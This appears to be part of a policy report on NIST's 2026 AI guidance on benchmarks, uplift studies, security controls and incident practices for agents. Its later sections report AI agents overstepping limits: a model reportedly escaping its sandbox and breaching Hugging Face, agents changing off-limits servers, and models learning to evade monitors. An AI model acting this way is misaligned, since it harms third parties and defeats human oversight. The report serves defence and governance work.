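| NIST AI 600-1, Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | Final; no change known | Written in response to it |
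| NIST SP 800-218A, SSDF community profile | July 2024 | Final; no change known, though the SSDF is under revision | Written in response to it, but issued under a 2014 law |
| NIST AI 800-1, misuse guidance | Second public draft, January 2025 | Unfinished draft; no final version or withdrawal known | Written in response to it, but also cites a 2020 law and a 2024 memorandum |
| Dioptra | Version 1.1.0, February 2026 | Available; still on NIST's project list in November 2026 | Begun before the order; NIST later named it as a response |

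## NIST's 2026 drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies

In 2026, NIST published documents on automated benchmarks and uplift studies, two kinds of test that AI 800-1 recommends. It released a draft on running benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2) in January, a finished report on benchmark statistics (NIST AI 800-3) in February and a draft on uplift studies (NIST SP 2400-801) in November.

### From a question to a reported score

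CAISI released the first draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names its main readers as technical staff at organizations that develop, use or independently test AI systems. The draft covers language models and agents, and divides benchmark evaluation into three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

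Suppose the hypothetical company wants to know whether its coding model is good at hacking. That question is too vague to test, so the company first has to narrow it, for instance to whether the model finds flaws in web applications more often than last year's version did. It then looks for a benchmark that measures this. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, builds on NIST's draft and gives more detail on choosing a benchmark. It advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves, check whether models may have seen them in training, and avoid benchmarks on which all the leading models already score close to the maximum.

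The second stage begins with a protocol that fixes the prompts, settings, number of attempts, and grading. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's four design principles: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost control, and performance optimization (also called elicitation).

These principles can conflict. If the coding model solves 40% of a set of puzzles with a standard prompt and 55% with one its engineers tuned, while a rival solves 45% and 50%, the rival wins with the standard prompt and the coding model wins when each has its best prompt. The International Network's answer is to keep the grading identical in every case and choose how far to standardize the prompts based on the purpose of the test. The tuned scores matter more when testing for misuse.

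The company then runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their format, for example, would make a dangerous model look harmless.

In the third stage, the company estimates how uncertain the score is, shares the details and limits its claims to what the test supports. NIST suggests considering results for individual questions as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts of the model's work as an emerging practice.

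The draft focuses on what models can do, though NIST says many of its practices also apply to testing other properties, such as robustness. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other types of test. Evaluators who use automated benchmarks risk measuring only what a computer can easily score.

### Two meanings of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Evaluators often report the two as one quantity.

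Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about insecure code, and the coding model always gives the same answer to the same question. It gets 70 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, and repeating the test would change nothing. But another author might have written 100 slightly harder questions. If the 100 questions are a random sample of the wider class, the standard error of the generalized accuracy is

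√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 61% to 79%.

Suppose an equally consistent rival model gets 64 right. The coding model succeeds on 16 questions that the rival fails, and the reverse is true of 10. The coding model is certainly 6 points better on this benchmark, but the interval for the difference on the wider class of questions runs from about −4 to +16 points, so the rival could be the better model. A company that used a relative test to show that its model was no more dangerous than an existing one could easily make the mistake of assuming that a difference on the benchmark holds for the wider class.

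Running each question more often narrows the interval only if the model's answers to the same question vary. If a second model had a 70% chance of success on every question, ten runs of each would narrow its interval to about 3 points either side. The consistent coding model's interval would narrow only with more questions. The two models also pose different risks. An attacker who can make three independent attempts at each task would succeed about 97% of the time with the inconsistent model, but only 70% with the consistent one.

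Keller and colleagues recommend a method that can separate these sources of variation, the generalized linear mixed model. In simplified form, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and combines the evidence from all the models tested.

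Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that the method produced narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but required more assumptions about the data. In a benchmark of science questions, the difficulty of questions for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. A model's failure at an "easy" test may therefore not mean that it would fail at a harder one.

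Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so for a benchmark of hacking puzzles, it does not measure how well a model could hack a hospital's network.

### Comments on the benchmark draft

NIST did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the known comments are those that commenters released themselves. The Princeton researchers argued that the draft should treat reliability as an objective alongside ability. They divide reliability into consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it handles reworded requests or technical faults), predictability (whether it can detect when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are).

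Their evidence comes from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they tested only a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

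They asked NIST to recommend running every task several times, with different wordings and conditions, and reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average. A benchmark of 500 questions, with five runs of each in three wordings, would require 7,500 answers instead of 500. The extra runs are easiest to justify when an agent acts without supervision, because a hospital would care much more about one deleted database than about ten badly formatted reports.

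The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to make behavioural safety a separate area of evaluation and to address tests that support certification. It pointed out that insurers and regulators, many of whom have no technical training, increasingly use such results. A coalition of civil rights groups, in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), welcomed the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and stressed that evaluation standards determine what people measure.

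No final version of AI 800-2 is known to have appeared. The International Network's July 2026 guide still linked to the initial draft.

### The draft on uplift studies

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI (formerly CAISI) announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February 2027, compared with 60 days for AI 800-2.

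NIST uses "uplift" for help with ordinary work as well as help with misuse. In March 2026, it described a research collaboration that would inform advice on measuring "workforce or productivity uplift". The same kind of experiment can test whether a model helps programmers repair software or helps beginners attack it.

Researchers outside NIST had also been working on standards for these studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and reported solutions such as shared task libraries and test systems that record the version of everything a study used. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, took four kinds of validity from older experimental sciences and added a principle on transparency. Their five principles are useful for examining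 the largest public laboratory trial of this kind.

### What the trial with 153 beginners can exclude

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped beginners with laboratory work similar to making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to leading models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

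| Principle | Question | Answer in this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical validity | Could the trial detect an effect that matters? | Only a large one, because few people finished |
| Internal validity | Did access to the models cause any difference? | Random assignment and assessors who did not know the groups make this a fair comparison |
| Construct validity | Do the tasks represent the danger? | In part; participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory |
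| External validity | Would the result hold elsewhere? | Most participants were undergraduates, and the models date from mid-2025 |
| Transparency | Can others check the work? | Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group |

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people with the models had finished, that group's rate would have been 7.8%, and the models would have appeared to help.

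The trial does rule out some large effects. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would finish without the models and 40.4% with them. Four of the 77 beginners given the models finished within eight weeks, so the true rate for such beginners with these models is very unlikely to exceed about 13%, far below the 40.4% assumed.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would require roughly 250 to 300 people in each group. Under the misuse guidance's risk calculation, doubling the success rate also doubles the expected harm if nothing else changes, so the trial is weak evidence that the added risk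 was small.

Other results point towards a modest benefit. Of the participants who used the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was larger and significant among people who attended regularly, but that comparison excludes 25 participants after random assignment, and testing more tasks makes it likelier that one such difference will appear by chance. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later analysed all the tasks together. They estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

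They also tracked progress through 22 intermediate steps, and the group with the models was ahead at 21 of them. These results are not independent, because the same people appear throughout and had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. But a study that recorded only success or failure would have missed this evidence.

More practised users might have gained more from the models than the participants did. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the group with the models never uploaded an image for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the result does not rule out a larger effect from later models. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial.

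The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test how much protection those give.

### What became of Objective 4

AI 800-2 cites the misuse guidance, AI 800-1, which NIST had stopped visibly working on a year earlier. The table compares Objective 4 with the 2026 documents.

| Advice in Objective 4 | Counterpart in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a test relates to the misuse | Stages one and three of AI 800-2 | More precise, but written for tests of any kind |
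| Get the model's best performance | Performance optimization in AI 800-2 | Survives, and now has to compete with comparability and cost |
| Keep records that let others repeat the test | AI 800-2 on sharing data | More precise, with results by question and transcripts |
| Allow for uncertainty in the results | AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 | Much more precise for benchmark scores |
| Study people who work with the model's help | SP 2400-801 | Has a draft of its own |
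| Have a red team attack the safeguards | None in AI 800-2 or AI 800-3 | No known successor |
| Estimate harm in the world from test results | None in AI 800-2 or AI 800-3 | No known successor |

NIST has made the most progress on the tests that are easiest to standardize. The coding company can now report its benchmark score with a proper margin of error. It still has to use the unfinished January 2025 draft to decide how long a red team should work or to estimate how many more hospitals a gang could attack with the model's help.

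## Security controls and incident practices for AI agents

A red team can show that an agent is easy to hijack, but the company using it still has to decide how to protect it. In August 2025, NIST began consulting on security controls for AI systems, including agents. In October 2026, it and two other agencies published practices for cases where an agent breaks its operator's rules without having been attacked.

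### From attack classes to controls

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are specific protections such as logging what users do or limiting which files they can open. Many organizations already use the catalogue, so NIST chose to adapt it to AI through control overlays. Each overlay tailors a selection of controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and AI development.

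An annotated outline by NIST (2026) shows how to select security controls for predictive AI. NIST's staff match the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in SP 800-53, mark the controls that an organization with moderate security should already have, and adapt the selection to how the AI is used. The outline covers 11 controls, including five from that moderate level.

An overlay can change a control's requirement, the values an organization fills in, or the accompanying explanation. NIST did not change the requirements of any of the 11 controls. For vulnerability scanning, it suggested when to scan, for example after a significant change to the model. For the other 10, it changed only the explanation, mostly to point out parts of an AI system that administrators might overlook, such as data pipelines and model files.

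Because the method starts from a list of attacks, it could miss controls that matter only when a system fails without an attacker. AI 100-2 excludes unintentional failures, so the overlays would need another source to cover them.

### Least privilege for an agent

Control AC-06, least privilege, limits each user to the access their work requires. In the outline, NIST applies it to both people and "non-human identities" such as AI agents. NIST says organizations should consider giving automated services their own accounts, restricted to particular data, model files and computers. It expects the permissions to change over a system's life.

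Suppose a hospital uses the technicians' tool built on the hypothetical company's coding model. The table shows how the hospital might apply the control to a technician and to the agent.

| Question | Technician | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which account? | The technician's own | A separate one, so the logs show whether the agent or the technician acted |
| Access to what? | The 40 systems the technician maintains | The two systems that the current repair involves |
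| For how long? | Until the technician changes jobs | Until the repair is finished |
| Who can install a change? | The technician | The agent prepares it and the technician approves it |

If the agent instead used the technician's account, it could reach 38 systems that had nothing to do with the repair. Least privilege blocks that access whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or it has strayed from its task on its own. But the agent could still damage the two systems it is allowed to change. The limits also slow down repairs that turn out to involve a third system, because someone has to approve the extra access.

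### The Cybersecurity Framework profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) helps organizations decide which cyber risks to deal with first. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, adapt it to AI. Their preliminary draft, NIST IR 8596, has three focus areas:

- "Secure" concerns protecting AI systems, such as the hospital's repair agent.
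- "Defend" concerns using AI for security, for instance to sort thousands of alerts.
- "Thwart" concerns resisting attacks that use AI, such as convincing emails that a gang has written with a chatbot.

"Thwart" deals with the same kind of harm as AI 800-1 but from the victim's side. A hospital can prepare for more convincing phishing emails without knowing which company's model wrote them. It could use the profile to set its priorities and an overlay to choose controls.

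### Where both projects stood in December 2026

NIST had not finished the overlays or the profile. In January 2026, it planned five reports on the overlays, IR 8605 and IR 8605A to 8605D, the last of which would cover agents. It intended to release drafts of the first two by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the predictive AI draft that summer and the agent draft by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*.

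In early December, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the newest draft. The hospital therefore has no agent overlay to follow and would have to adapt AC-06 itself. The page's last update, on 20 October, only renamed the project, previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST still plans to draw on SP 800-218A, its companion to the SSDF, and on the draft of AI 800-1, so parts of the misuse guidance could still become controls for developers even if NIST never finishes AI 800-1.

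Pillitteri had also expected the CSF profile in the summer. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* gave its status as "Reviewing Comments", although the comment period had ended on 30 January. NIST had held a workshop in January and three online sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the participants' main concerns, including consistent terms for AI and the profile's stability over time.

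### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" (SI) here means AI in general. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but businesses that deploy agents may use them too. CISA singled out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

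National Law Review describes all ten, which the table groups by stage.

| Stage | Practices | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organizational readiness | Give agents only the access they need, and practise for incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checks on the monitors | Notice when an agent leaves its task, and keep it from interfering with the monitoring |
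| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent, pause similar ones and keep enough records to explain what happened |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restarting | Confirm that the repaired controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warn victims, meet legal duties and share lessons |

Practice 1 applies least privilege, the principle in AC-06, to agents in training and testing. The agencies also advise operators to expect that agents will often find weaknesses in the operators' controls. An organization should start or resume a training run or test only when its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

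The recovery stage includes "training-safe recovery", which has no equivalent in ordinary incident response. After an incident during training, the company should avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. If the coding company penalized its model whenever a monitor caught it breaking a rule, the model might learn to avoid the monitor rather than follow the rule.

Practice 5 may conflict with privacy rules, because logs used to explain an agent's actions can contain customers' data. National Law Review advises companies to decide how long to keep these logs before an incident. It also expects courts, insurers and customers to use the practices as a measure of reasonable conduct. SIIA had feared a similar use of AI 800-1.

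On 1 May, Edwards (2026) reported in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that security agencies from the United States and four allies had published advice on adopting agents, with "behavior risks" among its five categories. National Law Review therefore overstates the novelty of the October practices when it calls them the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The practices are new mainly in their focus on training and testing, and in their definition of an incident.

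### When nobody gives the instruction

An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's limits on a task or measures for human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have written a rule against the exact action. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

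The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into someone else's computers. The definition also includes harm outside computing, such as unauthorized payments or physical movements of a machine.

AI 800-1 and AI 100-2 both centre on a malicious person. The table applies the different categories to the coding model.

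| Event | Source of the action | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes ransomware for a gang | A customer's request | Misuse |
| The agent reads a malicious web page and sends patient files to an outside address | An attacker's instruction | Prompt injection |
| To finish a repair, the agent changes a server that the hospital had put off limits | The agent's own choice of method | Control incident |
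| The agent attempts the same change, but an access limit stops it | The agent's own choice of method | Probably a near-miss |
| The agent installs a faulty repair on the correct server | An error within the task | Malfunction |

The hospital may at first be unable to tell a prompt injection from a control incident, since both can begin with an agent reaching a system it should not. The safest response is to stop the agent and then look for the cause, which determines the repair. If the cause was a prompt injection, the hospital can block the malicious page and reduce the agent's exposure to outside text. A control incident has no attacker to block, and every other agent built on the same model may behave the same way.

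"Significant" and "implicit" both require judgement, so two companies could count the same event differently. A company might report few control incidents because it reads the definition narrowly.

### Whether the older guidance covered the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reportedly escaped its test environment and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No criminal had misused or hijacked the model. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* includes the incident among several cases in which agents that had not been instructed to attack crossed boundaries researchers expected to hold.

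The older documents would have covered only parts of this incident.

| Document | Coverage | Most relevant advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Yes, in general terms | Stop development while the risk is unacceptable |
| AI 800-1 | No, because nobody set out to misuse the model | Test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks |
| AI 100-2 | No, because nobody attacked the model | Limit the damage a model can do if it follows harmful instructions |
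| SP 800-218A | In part | Monitor development environments for suspicious activity |

Of the technical documents, SP 800-218A comes closest to covering incidents caused by AI agents, because the alerts it recommends for suspicious activity can work whether a person or an agent is responsible. However, it focuses mainly on protecting the model from people and gives no advice on what developers owe an outside organization that their model has broken into.

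The timing also falls outside most of AI 800-1. Its safeguards and monitoring mainly protect the public once a model is available, and it treats testing as a way to find dangers before then. It recommends that testers get the best performance from a model, give it suitable tools and try it without safeguards. These are good ways to measure what an attacker could do, but they also make an agent more dangerous if it gets out of the test environment. In early 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested treating the model itself as a possible insider threat, which would have closed part of this gap.

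Stricter isolation makes tests less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI and security companies were considering whether to connect test environments to the internet to learn how models behave in realistic conditions. As a compromise, the agencies advise letting an agent reach only approved addresses, through a gateway that the operator monitors. Open access also has risks. According to the National CIO Review, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and later found that they had taken unauthorized actions in the real world.

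### What the practices offer victims

Hugging Face was not training or testing the agent that broke into it, so it was outside the practices' main audience. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that most victims are also outside that audience. The co-founder writes that four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized action by agents between July and October 2026, and estimates from company reports and other documented cases that the real number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

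Under Practice 8, AI companies should notify the affected organizations and share a timeline with them, but a late warning may be of little use. The Mitiga executive reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. An organization that keeps its logs for 90 days, which the executive calls typical, would have had six days left to save the earliest evidence.

The executive also objects that the practices' list of things to monitor leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. AC-06 covers identity, so the missing agent overlay could fill much of this gap. Until the overlay is published, a hospital can keep its own logs of what each agent account does and store them where the agent cannot change them.

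Reporting control incidents to NIST and the NSA is voluntary, though existing legal duties to report cyberattacks still apply. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Plans for revising incident-response guidance

*Incident Response Recommendations* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the first revision since 2012 of SP 800-61, NIST's incident-response guide. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on how such guidance should change for AI, and more than 400 people took part. NIST describes the results and its next steps in IR 8621.

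The workshop followed an instruction in the AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan as calling for preparation so that "if systems fail" the effects on critical services are small. This task is wider than what SP 800-61 now covers, because a system can fail without an attack. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the workshop that AI can be the victim of an incident or a means of deception, and that the victim role fits the working definition NIST shares with CISA.

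Participants identified several ways AI complicates ordinary incident response, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that also has access to other services, so responders may have to withdraw its permissions everywhere. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same model can behave differently the next time. Investigators also need records from several suppliers, which customers may be unable to get unless their contracts guarantee access.

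MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, possibly in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, so the same guidance would cover both a faulty repair by the hospital's agent and a hijacking. NIST also plans to examine its log management guide, SP 800-92, and to set up a community of practitioners to share lessons from incidents. IR 8621 sets no deadlines for this work, and NIST has not yet committed to either part.
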